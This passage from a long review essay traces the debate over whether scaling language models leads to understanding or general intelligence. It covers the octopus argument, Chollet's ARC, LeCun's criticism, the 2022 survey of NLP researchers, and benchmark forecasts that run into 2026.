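Michael's more important objection was that the octopus could learn part of a word's meaning before it left the sea. Suppose it has worked out from the messages where every colour word falls on scales from light to dark, warm to cool, and saturated to washed out, but doesn't know what any of these words refer to. It then follows the cable ashore, and A shows it examples of colours at both ends of each scale. The octopus can now pick out lavender without ever having been shown it. Michael thought it must have learned the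 word partly underwater and partly on land. If so, text can teach a great deal about meaning, and the remaining question is how much contact with the world a learner needs to use what it has learned. He thought the amount could be quite small.

Text may provide some of that contact. Bender and Koller had argued that a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub would not learn to run programs, because it would never see their inputs and outputs. But programmers also write tests, which state what a piece of code should return for a given input. Bender and Koller replied that a developer would have to equip the model to recognise these tests, which would give it more than form. Michael disagreed, arguing that tests are easy to identify and that a model predicting the next token in a test is, in effect, predicting a program's output.

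Michael still thought Bender and Koller had a point, because a learner may need to carry out experiments to discover what causes what, and the octopus in their thought experiment can only listen. He also noted that nothing in a language model's training separates true statements from those that encyclopedias, newspapers or schools commonly repeat.

Michael warned both sides about their use of evidence. At a symposium in 2015, someone asked Leora Morgenstern, who had helped to propose the Winograd test of pronouns, what it would mean if a statistical system passed. She answered that the test would then not be the one its designers had thought it was. By 2020 several systems had scored over 90 per cent while failing other tests of understanding, so Michael thought she had been right. But if critics give this answer every time, no result can count against them.

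### What did the proofs establish?

*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) states the question about programmers' tests mathematically. Its idealised learner can look up, any finite number of times, whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. The learner succeeds if another program can use its representations of any two expressions to determine whether they are equal in every context.

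The learner always succeeds in a language where an expression has the same value wherever it appears, as in simple arithmetic. It goes through all strings in a fixed order, uses a query to check whether each one equals the given expression, and records the position of the first match. "2+2" and "4" receive the same number because the same string is the first match for both.

A learner can fail to work out which expressions are equivalent when their values depend on context. Merrill and colleagues constructed a family of languages that differ only in a hidden number, M, which may be infinite. Programs in these languages check whether some number n is less than M. Suppose the learner tries numbers up to a million and the answer is always yes. If M is infinite, the check is equivalent to the word "true" in every program. If M is 1,000,001, the check differs from "true" whenever n is above a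 million. The learner can try only finitely many numbers, so it can't rule out a value of M just beyond them.

Merrill and colleagues thought this strengthened Bender and Koller's case. They expected natural language to be harder to learn than code, but proved nothing about natural language. The result is weak evidence of a practical limit. The learner fails only because it must be right about numbers of every size. Merrill and colleagues explain in a footnote that if there is a largest n, the learner can find M by repeatedly halving the range. For a maximum of one million, that takes about 20 questions. The obstacle also has little to do with text, since the proof holds even if the learner's questions reveal what speakers intend, and a person who could run the programs but didn't know M would face the same difficulty.

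A later proof was more encouraging for text-only training. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) showed that a model that had learned to predict its training text perfectly would contain enough information to determine whether one sentence follows from another, assuming the people who wrote the text followed some basic principles of communication. No real model predicts text perfectly, so the proof shows what information text contains, but not what any real model has learned.

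These results did not settle whether a larger model could understand language, and NLP researchers were still almost evenly divided on the question in 2022. In a section of *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), Christopher Potts, Thomas Icard and colleagues wrote that it was far from obvious that such models could ever understand language, but that they knew of no definitive reason why they couldn't. They concluded that scepticism about future models "may be premature".

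### Does language require experience of the world?

Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues (2020) relied less on a definition of meaning when they argued, in *Experience Grounds Language*, that a machine would need perception, action and social contact to learn language fully. They reasoned that people don't write down what they expect everyone to know from seeing, hearing and handling things, so a model that learns only from text will miss some of it. People also learn by acting and observing what happens, and they learn what words do by trying them out on each other.

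"Experience Grounds Language" described five "World Scopes", each giving a learner more information than the last. It considered how learners in the first four would handle the question "Is an orange more like a baseball or more like a banana?"

| World Scope | What the learner can use | What it might make of the question |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Corpus | A limited collection of text | All three are things people can hold |
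| 2. Internet | Anything people have written | Oranges and baseballs both roll |
| 3. Perception | Also sights, sounds and touch | It can compare how easily the objects deform, but may misjudge the force needed |
| 4. Embodiment | Also the results of its own actions | An orange handles like a baseball, but has a peel and is edible like a banana |
| 5. Social | Also the effects of its words on people | Not discussed |

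For the social scope, they borrowed an example from the philosopher J. L. Austin in which someone has painted "BULL" on a fence beside a field. To understand the word, a reader has to realise that the writer meant it as a warning and that the bull is on the other side of the fence.

Bisk and colleagues placed most NLP research in the second scope and argued that text was bringing diminishing returns. They held this view despite GPT-3's gain on LAMBADA, the last-word test, because the gain required ten times as many parameters and left a quarter of the test unsolved. But they used GPT-3's score without examples in its prompt, so models could learn more from text than that figure suggested.

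Most of the argument counts against training only on text, not against scaling. Someone who accepted it could still expect a very large transformer trained on video, sound and text to do much better, and Henighan and colleagues soon found that loss fell predictably with scale for images and video too. *Grounding 'Grounding' in NLP* (2021) reports that work on sights and sounds had already been growing for a decade, but finds no clear growth in work on embodiment.

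The fourth and fifth scopes are harder to reconcile with scaling as most laboratories practised it, because a model trained on a fixed collection of recordings can't try things out. Bisk and colleagues wrote that nobody can learn language from a television. Bender and Koller had cited some evidence for this. Dutch children who chose to watch German programmes did not learn German from them. But a model can process far more material than a child, so the limits on children's learning may not apply. The strong scaling hypothesis also requires only "enough varied data", which could include records of a model's own actions, though these would be much harder to collect than web pages.

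Bisk and colleagues made two claims that would be objections to larger networks whatever data they were trained on. They thought neural networks would probably never reliably infer that people, events and causes exist unless designers built in a preference for such explanations. They also thought the usual training loss discourages models from learning properly about rare events. Gwern's pretraining argument implies the opposite, because a model that keeps track of people and causes will predict text better. Bisk and colleagues did not test either claim on models of different sizes.

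### Can data buy intelligence?

François Chollet, a researcher at Google, objected to how the field measured progress. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that a high score on a task shows skill, and that developers can raise skill as much as they like by adding training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. To measure it, a tester has to account for what the system knew at the start, how much experience it has had, and how different the new tasks are from anything it has encountered.

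Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and both reach 90 per cent on a new task, one after 100 examples and the other after a million. A leaderboard would rank them equally, but the first is far more intelligent by Chollet's definition. He used chess to explain why people overlook the difference between skill and intelligence. A person who plays chess well must have learned it using abilities that are also useful for other tasks. A chess program may have no such abilities, because its programmers supplied the intelligence.

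Chollet proposed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which is unrelated to the school science test with the same initials. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids in which the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet based the puzzles on knowledge as close as possible to what people are born with, so that wide reading would not help a solver much. The puzzles remained difficult for several years, but models had nearly mastered the original set by the time of *PotARCin* (2026).

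Few-shot prompting addressed part of Chollet's complaint. He had described AI systems as unable to take on new tasks without a lot of help from researchers, and GPT-3's users could set up a new task in a few lines of text. But the examples in a prompt made up only a tiny part of the text GPT-3 had processed. By Chollet's standard, a good score on translation shows skill that came from OpenAI's use of training data. GPT-3's success at removing stray symbols from words is better evidence that it could acquire a new skill, though a very simple one.

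Chollet's argument shows that high scores would not prove that a model is intelligent, but it does not show that predicting text can't produce intelligence. A larger model might also learn new tasks more efficiently, and on LAMBADA only the larger GPT-3 models had benefited from the fill-in-the-blank examples.

People can also reject the definition of intelligence as efficiency in learning. In a dialogue in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), one speaker doubts that this efficiency covers everything people mean by intelligence, but accepts that it is a sign of it. Chollet himself thought skill was the right thing to measure when a developer only wants a system to do a particular task. Someone interested mainly in which jobs machines could do might not care how much data the machines had needed. But data can't give a system skill at a task that nobody has anticipated, unless what the system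 learned elsewhere carries over.

### LeCun's aeroplane

On 27 October 2020, Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, posted that GPT-3 was entertaining and perhaps slightly useful for creative work, but worse than other approaches at answering questions and holding conversations, according to The Next Web's *Facebook’s chief AI scientist says GPT-3 is ‘not very good’* (2020). He compared scaling up language models to "building high-altitude airplanes to go to the moon". The aeroplanes might break altitude records, he said, but reaching the moon would take a completely different approach.

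The analogy implies that a method can keep improving and still never reach its goal. Aeroplanes can't fly to the moon because wings need air and there is none on the way, but the analogy doesn't identify what would limit language models. According to The Decoder's later article *Why large AI language models don't lead to human-like AI*, the limitations LeCun saw were not technical, so he probably had in mind something about language itself, much as Bisk and colleagues did. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun was still arguing that models such as GPT-4, which generate text one token after another, would not lead to superhuman intelligence.

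The analogy fairly illustrates why better benchmark scores could not show that language models would reach general intelligence, since altitude records can also keep rising for a while when there is a ceiling ahead. But the scores were not evidence that the models would stop short either, and nobody had a theory of language models comparable to what engineers know about wings.

LeCun supported his opinion with tests by Nabla, a medical technology company that two of his former Facebook colleagues had helped to found. In *Doctor GPT-3*, Riera, Rousseau and Baudelaire tried GPT-3 on a range of healthcare tasks. It seemed helpful with simple administration and with finding information in long documents. *GPT-3 Is No MD*, a short account of the tests, mentions a four-page document about insurance benefits. But GPT-3 overlooked a patient's 6 p.m. deadline when booking an appointment, made basic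 errors in diagnosis and gave reckless advice about mental health. Nabla's team concluded that it was "nowhere near" ready to help significantly in medicine. OpenAI had already warned customers that healthcare was a high-stakes use and that it did not support using the model for diagnosis.

These were good reasons to keep GPT-3 away from patients, but they were not evidence of a limit to what scaling could achieve, because Nabla's team didn't compare models of different sizes. To look for a limit, the team could have given the same cases to smaller versions of GPT-3 and checked whether mistakes about time and causes kept becoming rarer as the models grew.

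### Understanding and harm in "Stochastic Parrots"

Bender returned to the subject in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), written with Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Shmargaret Shmitchell. They described a language model as a stochastic parrot, a program that strings pieces of text together according to probability, without reference to meaning. They also warned about the models' cost, biases and effects on people.

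Bender and her co-authors drew on Bender and Koller's argument and on experiments for their claim about understanding. Bowman quoted their statement that "no actual language understanding is taking place" in systems based on language models, and he objected to some of the evidence, which came from test sets that researchers had filtered with the help of weak models. Bender and her co-authors described this filtering as a careful way to remove misleading cues. Bowman distrusted absolute scores on these sets and on tests made up of examples a model had gotten wrong.

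The other warnings could apply even to a model that understood every word. Training a very large model takes a great deal of energy and money, and few organisations can afford it. Text from the web represents some groups much better than others and contains many prejudices, which a model can reproduce. Developers can't read hundreds of billions of words to find out what they are training on.

One of the warnings is closer to the argument about meaning. People tend to assume that a person's intentions are behind fluent text, as A did with the octopus, and may trust the text more than they should. But even this warning depends only on the text sometimes being wrong in ways that readers don't notice.

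Bowman shows that someone could accept the warnings without accepting the claim about understanding. He thought the field had no reliable way to reduce its models' biases and no reason to believe that larger scale would resolve them satisfactorily. He also expected more capable models to do more harm as well as more good, which would make the warnings matter most if language models turned out to be much more than parrots.

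## How many researchers, and which laboratories, expected scaling to succeed?

Bender, Chollet, Gwern and LeCun were widely read, but their readership is a poor guide to how many researchers agreed with them. The best count comes from a 2022 survey of NLP researchers by Michael and colleagues. Earlier evidence is less direct and consists of surveys about when machines would match people, and of the leading laboratories' public statements, spending and published models.

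### The 2022 survey of NLP researchers

Michael and colleagues asked respondents to rate 32 statements on a four-point scale from "agree" to "disagree", with no neutral option. Respondents could also call a statement ill-posed, say they knew too little or decline to answer, and the published percentages exclude those responses. They then estimated what percentage of people in the field would agree with each statement, choosing from five ranges such as 40 to 60 per cent.

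The survey targeted people who had written at least two papers for the field's core conferences and journals in the previous three years. The team calculated that 6,323 people qualified, and 327 of them, about 5 per cent, took part. Respondents were volunteers, and 37 per cent of them had heard about the survey on Twitter, so the results may be less accurate than those from a random sample of the same size, where a result of 17 per cent would have a margin of error of about 4 points. Compared with the membership of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the United States was overrepresented (58 per cent of respondents and 35 per cent of members) and China was underrepresented (3 per cent of respondents and 9 per cent of members).

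| Statement (shortened) | Agreed (per cent) | Average prediction (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up established techniques will be enough to solve practically any important NLP problem | 17 | 47 |
| Recent large-scale models are significant steps towards AGI | 57 | Close to the result |
| Some important problems will require explicit structures from linguistic theory | 50 | 12 to 19 points too low |
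| Some important problems will require strong built-in assumptions designed by experts | 51 | 12 to 19 points too low |
| A model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense | 51 | 49 |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72 | 58 |
| The field focuses too much on benchmark scores | 88 | 65 |

At most about 56 respondents agreed with the statement about scaling, which allowed for any computing power and data that might exist this century. The number who believed the strong scaling hypothesis was probably not much larger, because anyone who expected existing methods to produce AGI this century should have agreed with the statement. A machine able to do most intellectual tasks could presumably handle the important problems in language.

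Respondents overestimated support for scaling by 30 percentage points, the largest error in the survey. Michael and colleagues suggested that unsure respondents may guess something near 50 per cent. That could explain the prediction of 47 per cent, but not why respondents guessed well below 50 for the two statements about linguistic structure and built-in assumptions, which half of them accepted. Many evidently thought their colleagues had more faith in scaling, and less in linguistics, than they really had.

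Liam Dugan was a new doctoral student when he read the survey at his first ACL conference. He told Quanta Magazine in 2025 that he had seen the field dividing into sides, including a "completely crazy side" that believed scaling would lead to general intelligence. He dismissed those people until ChatGPT came out.

### Why did many see progress towards AGI but reject pure scaling?

If 57 per cent saw recent models as significant steps towards AGI and only 17 per cent thought scaling would be enough for NLP, then about 40 per cent or more must have accepted the first claim but not the second. For example, a researcher might think that AGI will need both a large pretrained model and a better form of memory that nobody has invented. That researcher could call GPT-3 a significant step and still deny that a larger GPT-3 would be enough. This view is close to the weak scaling hypothesis, although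 some of the 40 per cent may have given computing power a smaller role.

The wording also made the scaling statement much harder to accept than the AGI statement. Respondents had reason to disagree if they could think of one important problem that existing techniques would never solve. The AGI statement mentioned only significant steps toward AGI, covered reinforcement learning as well as language models, and let respondents define AGI for themselves.

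Half the respondents thought explicit linguistic structure would be unnecessary, but at most 17 per cent can have thought so because they expected scaling to be enough. About a third must therefore have rejected both the view that scaling would be enough and the view that linguistic structure would be necessary, presumably because they expected new general-purpose methods. Michael and colleagues also asked where the most influential advances of the next ten years would come from. The most popular answer, with 33 per cent, was better ways of formulating problems and designing tasks, although respondents had predicted that it would be "hardware and data scaling".

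The 72 per cent who saw too much focus on scale were not all predicting that scaling would fail, since a person can think that a method works and still want the field to spend less time on it. They also tended to think that private firms had too much influence (a correlation of 0.43, where 1 would be a perfect match) and that the carbon footprint of large models was a major concern (0.38). Some of the opposition was probably to the companies that controlled this research, or to its environmental impact.

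Beliefs about understanding were more closely tied to expectations. People who thought a text-only model could understand language were more likely to see progress towards AGI (0.42) and to think scaling would be enough (0.30). In the United States, 61 per cent held this view, compared with 31 per cent in Europe. Because Americans were overrepresented, the overall figure of 51 per cent is probably too high for the field as a whole, and the 17 per cent for scaling may be too.

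These correlations are moderate, and the respondents did not divide into two camps. Michael and colleagues looked for opinions that varied together, and the strongest pattern, which they named "scaling maximalism", accounted for only 11.7 per cent of the variation in the answers. They also warned that some people may have answered as much to show which side they were on as to report a considered belief.

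### Can the results be applied to earlier years?

Nobody asked these questions in 2019, and the answers then might have been quite different. By May 2022 respondents could have used GPT-3 for up to two years and read about PaLM, whereas in 2019 they had little more than GPT-2 and fine-tuned models such as BERT to judge from. About a tenth of the 2022 respondents had published NLP research only since 2019.

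Support for scaling was probably lower in 2019 than in 2022, because the new evidence gave sceptics reasons to change their minds. But it may not have risen steadily, since the dispute over the 2021 paper on stochastic parrots may have hardened opposition. Kalika Bali, a researcher at Microsoft, recalled in the Quanta interviews that the NLP community "organized themselves for and against" the paper. Using the 17 per cent as an estimate for 2019 means assuming that these influences cancelled out.

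### Did forecasts of AGI measure belief in scaling?

Several earlier surveys asked AI researchers when machines would match people, but a researcher's answer doesn't reveal whether they expected scaling to succeed. Someone who predicted AGI within ten years may have expected it to come from a new algorithm and considered larger networks a dead end. A researcher could also expect larger networks to lead to AGI but think that sufficiently powerful computers were fifty years away.

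Müller and Bostrom polled four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 and reported the poll in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). It came closer than the later surveys to asking how AGI would be built, because respondents could choose from a list of research approaches. According to results published by PT-AI, one of the conferences whose participants they polled, 47.9 per cent chose cognitive science, 39.6 per cent neural networks, 37.3 per cent faster hardware, 35.5 per cent large data sets and 32.5 per cent methods not yet known. Respondents could choose more than one approach, and those who chose faster hardware did not necessarily think it would be enough.

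The sample also limits what this poll can show. Toby Walsh pointed out in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) that 72 of the 170 respondents came from a conference on AGI, and only 29 from a list of the 100 most cited authors in AI. The AGI group had the highest response rate and typically gave earlier dates than the others. Walsh therefore surveyed more experts in AI and robotics.

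Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, surveyed 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. They collected the answers in May and June 2016, a year before Google introduced the transformer. Their paper is mostly about predicted dates, but they also asked how inputs such as better hardware affected the speed of AI research, which is closer to the question of scaling.

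Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, repeated much of this survey with researchers who had published at the same conferences in 2018. They received most of the answers in September and October 2019, after GPT-2 and before GPT-3, and 296 people gave the forecasts. They also surveyed the 2016 respondents again and could match the answers of 49 of them to their earlier ones.

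| Survey | Year of answers | What machines would have to do | Year with a 50 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | 2016 | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | 2061 |
| Grace and colleagues, employment version | 2016 | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than workers | 2138 |
| Walsh | 2017 | Most professions, at least as well as a typical person | 2061 for AI experts, 2065 for robotics experts |
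| Zhang and colleagues, new respondents | 2019 | More than 90 per cent of economically relevant tasks, better than the median person paid to do them | 2060 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 49 earlier respondents | 2019 | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | 2076 |

These dates depended heavily on how the question was worded, and they also varied with where respondents had studied. Grace and colleagues considered asking about "every task" and asking about "every occupation" to be logically similar, but the answers were 77 years apart. In both 2016 and 2019, people gave earlier dates when asked in what year AGI would have a 50 per cent chance than when asked how likely it was by a given year. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task in 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had been undergraduates in North America.

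By comparison, the arrival of transformers and BERT had little visible effect. When Zhang and colleagues recalculated the 2016 results with their own method, they got 2058, only two years earlier than the date from 2019. The 2019 definition was also easier to satisfy, so researchers whose opinions hadn't changed should have given an earlier date. The 49 people who answered the original question again moved their combined forecast from 2062 to 2076, but with so few people the change could have been due to chance. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) cautioned that Zhang and colleagues had reworded so many questions that much of their data could not be compared directly with the 2016 results.

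Forecasts about writing changed much more. In 2016 respondents gave a machine an even chance of writing a *New York Times* bestseller by 2059, and in 2019 the date was 2034. Zhang and colleagues thought transformers such as BERT might explain the change. They found no significant correlation between when a respondent expected such milestones and when that respondent expected human-level AI, although each milestone had only about 36 forecasts on average. It seems that researchers could be impressed by language models without concluding that AGI was closer.

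Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee also asked about timing in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), which gives forecasts for five scenarios in which AI transforms society. None of these surveys shows how many researchers expected scaling to be sufficient. At most, the results suggest that GPT-2 had not led machine-learning researchers as a group to expect AGI within a few years.

### What did OpenAI, Google Brain and DeepMind believe?

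In 2020, Gwern wrote that Google Brain and DeepMind did not believe in scaling the way OpenAI's leaders did, and named Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei among the believers at OpenAI. Gwern was an outsider who inferred this difference largely from what the laboratories had published and what their staff had said in public.

Sutskever's statements from the time support the claim about OpenAI. In summer 2019 he said of neural networks, "Give it the compute, give it the data, and it will do amazing things." His colleague Greg Brockman said that the team behind OpenAI's program for the computer game *Dota 2* kept expecting to reach a limit and never did. Wojciech Zaremba, a senior researcher at OpenAI, was surprised that existing reinforcement learning methods worked so well in the game once OpenAI ran them at a large enough scale.

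These remarks show confidence in existing methods, but Brockman and Zaremba were talking about using reinforcement learning to play a game. OpenAI's leaders could believe that such methods would lead to AGI without believing that predicting text would be enough, and the GPT-3 paper expressed doubt that it would be. Zaremba also recalled that before the *Dota* project some people at OpenAI had thought reinforcement learning might be a dead end.

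Spending is not a very reliable sign of what a laboratory believed about scaling. Gwern put the cost of training GPT-3 at about 5 million dollars, using list prices for rented computers and leaving out the earlier research. OpenAI had estimated that training AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, took 1,860 petaflop/s-days of computation. By that estimate, DeepMind had already used about half as much computation on Go as OpenAI later used on GPT-3, and roughly five times as much as Google used on T5. All three laboratories had access to enough computing power for a very large language model, and Google had far more money than OpenAI.

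OpenAI also had a commercial reason to bet on scaling. It had no wealthy parent company, so it had set up a subsidiary that could take outside money, and it needed impressive results to attract more investment. Gwern pointed out that OpenAI could not have beaten DeepMind by copying its approach, so it had little to lose if scaling failed. A small company in that position might reasonably try an idea it thought had only a modest chance of working.

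Gwern attributed the weak scaling hypothesis to DeepMind, particularly its chief executive, Demis Hassabis. On this view, researchers have to discover an algorithm for each major function of a mammal's brain, such as exploring, long-term memory or predicting events. Each part may need a great deal of computing power, but scale can't replace inventing it. Once the parts work together at the level of a rat, researchers can reach human level mostly by making them larger, because human brains follow the same basic plan. This would explain why DeepMind drew so much on neuroscience, and why it spent heavily on methods such as AlphaGo Zero's only after finding that they could be scaled. Gwern thought the programme would take another decade or two.

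Researchers at DeepMind may have disagreed about scaling. Gwern named co-founder Shane Legg as one of the few people who had long expected neural networks to succeed once computers were powerful enough. Legg had forecast AGI for about 2028, and in 2020 Gwern thought he probably still did, but was unsure of Legg's current views. DeepMind's publications were a poor guide to its plans, because it was about to train Gopher and would keep the model private for a year.

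Gwern described Google Brain as too practical to spend much on a speculative route to AGI. It had published T5 and even larger mixture-of-experts models, which Gwern thought it built mainly because they might improve Google Translate. The mood seems to have been different by the time Emily Bender began work on the paper about stochastic parrots. She told Quanta that Timnit Gebru, who then worked on AI ethics at Google, had described colleagues constantly urging the company to build a model bigger than OpenAI's. This second-hand account from 2025 is some evidence that researchers at Google cared about size, though they may have wanted to outdo a competitor without having any opinion about AGI.

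The published models fit Gwern's description of OpenAI as unusually committed, since the closest model of the same kind to GPT-3 in October 2020 was still Turing-NLG. Gwern saw little interest at Facebook and was unsure about Chinese companies, where AGI seemed to attract more interest and less hostility. Evidence from the time shows that OpenAI made the largest bet on scaling language models, but it is much weaker on what the staff of any laboratory privately expected.

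### Why did academics and scaling researchers know so little about each other?

Bowman thought that academic NLP researchers and industry's scaling researchers had come to understand events differently because they seldom talked to each other. The two groups also often published in different places. The GPT-3 paper appeared at NeurIPS, so it did not count towards eligibility for the survey of NLP researchers. This is one reason why the 17 per cent is not an estimate of opinion at OpenAI.

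The division was not simply between universities and companies. Interviewed in February 2023 about his paper on underclaiming, Bowman counted the more academic laboratories at Google, Meta and Microsoft as part of the NLP research community, which he said was reacting against hype from industry and "places like OpenAI" (Potts, 2023, *Podcast episode*). Of the industry researchers in the 2022 survey, 62 per cent had jobs oriented towards publishing, and many of them may have had more in common with university researchers than with OpenAI's staff.

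Some academics did meet the developers of new models, but meeting them was not enough to change their expectations. Ellie Pavlick of Brown University recalled a Google workshop for academics in New York where Jakob Uszkoreit presented the transformer. He stressed, almost teasingly, that its design used no knowledge of language and it worked very well anyway. Pavlick remembered that most of the audience dismissed it as a collection of "hacks". Thomas McCoy, who later helped to create HANS, recalled that members of his research team considered studying transformers in summer 2017 and decided they were "a flash in the pan".

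By 2022 academics knew that some people had great hopes for scaling. About three-quarters of the survey's respondents followed or posted about research on Twitter, and Dugan remembered going there for the pro-scaling side and to newsletters for the "angry linguistics side". Reading opponents' posts could make their views seem common without making their reasons any clearer. This may help explain why respondents predicted much more support for scaling than the survey found among them.

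In 2023, Bowman worried that researchers were splitting into those convinced that models worked and those convinced that they didn't, when both groups should have been testing them. He was on leave at Anthropic by then, so he was hardly a neutral observer, but he admitted that he had completely missed the promise of DecaNLP when he helped design GLUE. DecaNLP, a rival benchmark created by researchers at the software company Salesforce, described each task to the model in ordinary language, but hardly anyone in the field adopted it.

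## How well have the judgements made before 2022 held up?

Few people in this debate predicted what score a model would reach by a given date, so most of their claims are hard to check. The best exception is a forecasting contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, began in August 2021.

### Forecasts for 2022

Steinhardt recruited professional forecasters through the platform Hypermind. He asked them to predict the best score any model would have reached on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Two of the benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, suited language models. MATH contains open-answer problems from mathematics competitions for secondary-school students. MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions, from secondary-school to professional level.

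Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, compared the first forecasts with the results. The table's starting score for MMLU is the highest earlier score he lists, which came from a fine-tuned version of GPT-3.

| Benchmark | Best score when the contest began | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual score | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 6.9 | 12.7 | 50.3 | 37.6 |
| MMLU | 53.9 | 57.1 | 67.5 | 10.4 |

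On MATH, the forecasters expected a gain of about 6 points, and the actual gain was more than seven times as large. They had not expected a score above 50 until 2025. On MMLU, the actual gain was about four times the predicted gain. On both benchmarks, the forecasters had given very low probabilities to scores as high as the actual ones.

Timing exaggerated the forecasters' error on MATH. Google published the record score, from its model Minerva, on the very date the forecasts were for. If Google had published a day later, the record on that date would have been about 7 per cent, and the forecast of 12.7 per cent would have been too high. But the forecasters had predicted only about 21 per cent for June 2023, so the error would have appeared in that forecast instead.

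Hypermind's website also limited how much uncertainty a forecaster could express. Eli Lifland, who took part, thought there was a 40 per cent chance that a better interface would have brought the MMLU result within his range. He did not think it would have done the same for MATH. Steinhardt had also paid another group, Samotsvety, to forecast the MATH score for 2026 without those limits. They gave the score only about a one-in-four chance of exceeding 50.3 per cent by then.

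However, these forecasters overestimated how quickly models would improve at recognising images that someone had altered to cause mistakes. According to Open Philanthropy, an analysis of 64 settled questions about AI, published a month before the contest began, had found weak and inconclusive signs of a bias towards expecting progress too soon.

Steinhardt suspected that the typical machine-learning researcher would have done worse than the forecasters. He had thought their MATH predictions were bold, and somebody had told his group that the benchmark was pointless because its problems were far too hard for any model. He acknowledged that researchers had not recorded forecasts that could show whether he was right.

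### Where the gains in mathematics came from

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) reported that accuracy on MATH was rising very slowly with model size, and argued that if that continued, substantial progress would need better algorithms as well as scale. The breakdown of Minerva's MATH score in Steinhardt's *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (2022) helps to test this.

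Minerva was a version of PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model, trained further on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. It wrote out its working before each answer, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. It also attempted each problem many times and gave its most common answer, which works because there are many ways to get a problem wrong but few to get it right. Voting added almost 17 points, while using the 540-billion-parameter model instead of one with 62 billion added only 7.

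The MATH paper was therefore largely right about what progress would require, but the improvements came much sooner than the forecasters expected. The comparison can't show that size was unimportant, because even the smaller Minerva was huge by 2019 standards. To test that, researchers would also have to try the same techniques on much smaller models.

Size mattered more on MMLU in the following year. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, reports that GPT-4, with five examples in its prompt, held the record in June 2023, and he attributes the gain mainly to scaling up. The best MATH score by then was 69.6 per cent. Steinhardt's own forecasts from a year earlier had medians of 73 for MATH and 82 for MMLU, and both results fell comfortably within his range. The Hypermind forecasters again predicted much too low a score on MMLU, despite having had a chance to learn from the first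 year.

Models have since nearly mastered MATH, and researchers have moved on to harder tests. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved 88 per cent of the problems in FrontierMath's hardest group, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. An earlier Claude model had solved fewer than 10 per cent of them at the start of the year.

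### Did people go on preferring fine-tuned models?

nostalgebraist predicted in May 2020 that people building practical tools would always prefer fine-tuning to prompting. At the time, the scores supported him. On MMLU, fine-tuning raised GPT-3 from 43.9 to 53.9 per cent, and a fine-tuned version with only 6.7 billion parameters did about as well as the full model did with a prompt. But DeepMind's Gopher reached 60.0 with a prompt in December 2021, and its Chinchilla reached 67.5 the following March.

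These records don't show that prompting had become a better way to get a high score than fine-tuning. The contest rules barred models trained on MMLU's own data, so nobody could enter a model fine-tuned for the test in the way BERT's users had fine-tuned theirs. The rules for MATH allowed such training, and the record in June 2023 belonged to a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had fine-tuned on mathematics. A developer who cares about one task may still gain from training on it.

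nostalgebraist's prediction failed mainly as a forecast of what people would want. He had imagined a developer preparing labelled data and training a separate model for each job. Companies instead fine-tuned one model to follow instructions of all kinds, and their customers could then describe a new task in ordinary language. This is fine-tuning too, but the customer doesn't have to do it and gets a general tool. Accuracy on a fixed task was only part of what people were choosing between.

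BERT-style models are still useful for searching, sorting and labelling large amounts of text, which a small model can do quickly and cheaply. In December 2024, two years after ChatGPT came out, a group of companies and researchers released ModernBERT, an improved version of the design, for these purposes.

Small specialised models can also do surprisingly well on puzzles. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, mentions a 76-million-parameter model, smaller than the smallest GPT-2, that its developers trained from scratch. It scored 35.69 per cent on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to Chollet's grid puzzles. The previous year's winner scored 24.03 per cent on a separate, private set.

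### Greater reliability or new abilities?

In 2021 nostalgebraist argued that larger models mainly become more reliable at things smaller ones can already do. Minerva provides some of the best evidence for this, because its 62-billion-parameter version could solve most MATH problems but usually failed on a single attempt. It was right about 28 per cent of the time when it gave one answer per problem. Taking its most common answer from many attempts raised this to about 43 per cent. Given 256 attempts at each problem, it produced a correct solution with sound reasoning for at least 68 per cent of them.

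Chollet's newest test seems at first to support the opposite view. In ARC-AGI-3, a model plays simple games without being told the rules or the aim, so it has to explore, work out what counts as winning and plan its moves. People with no preparation solved all 135 games, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported when the test appeared in March 2026. The table shows the best score at four points in 2026 on the standard setup, which tests every developer's model under the same conditions.

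| Month in 2026 | Model | Score (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37 |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2 |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 |

The July score comes from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, the September score from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December score from Faisal.

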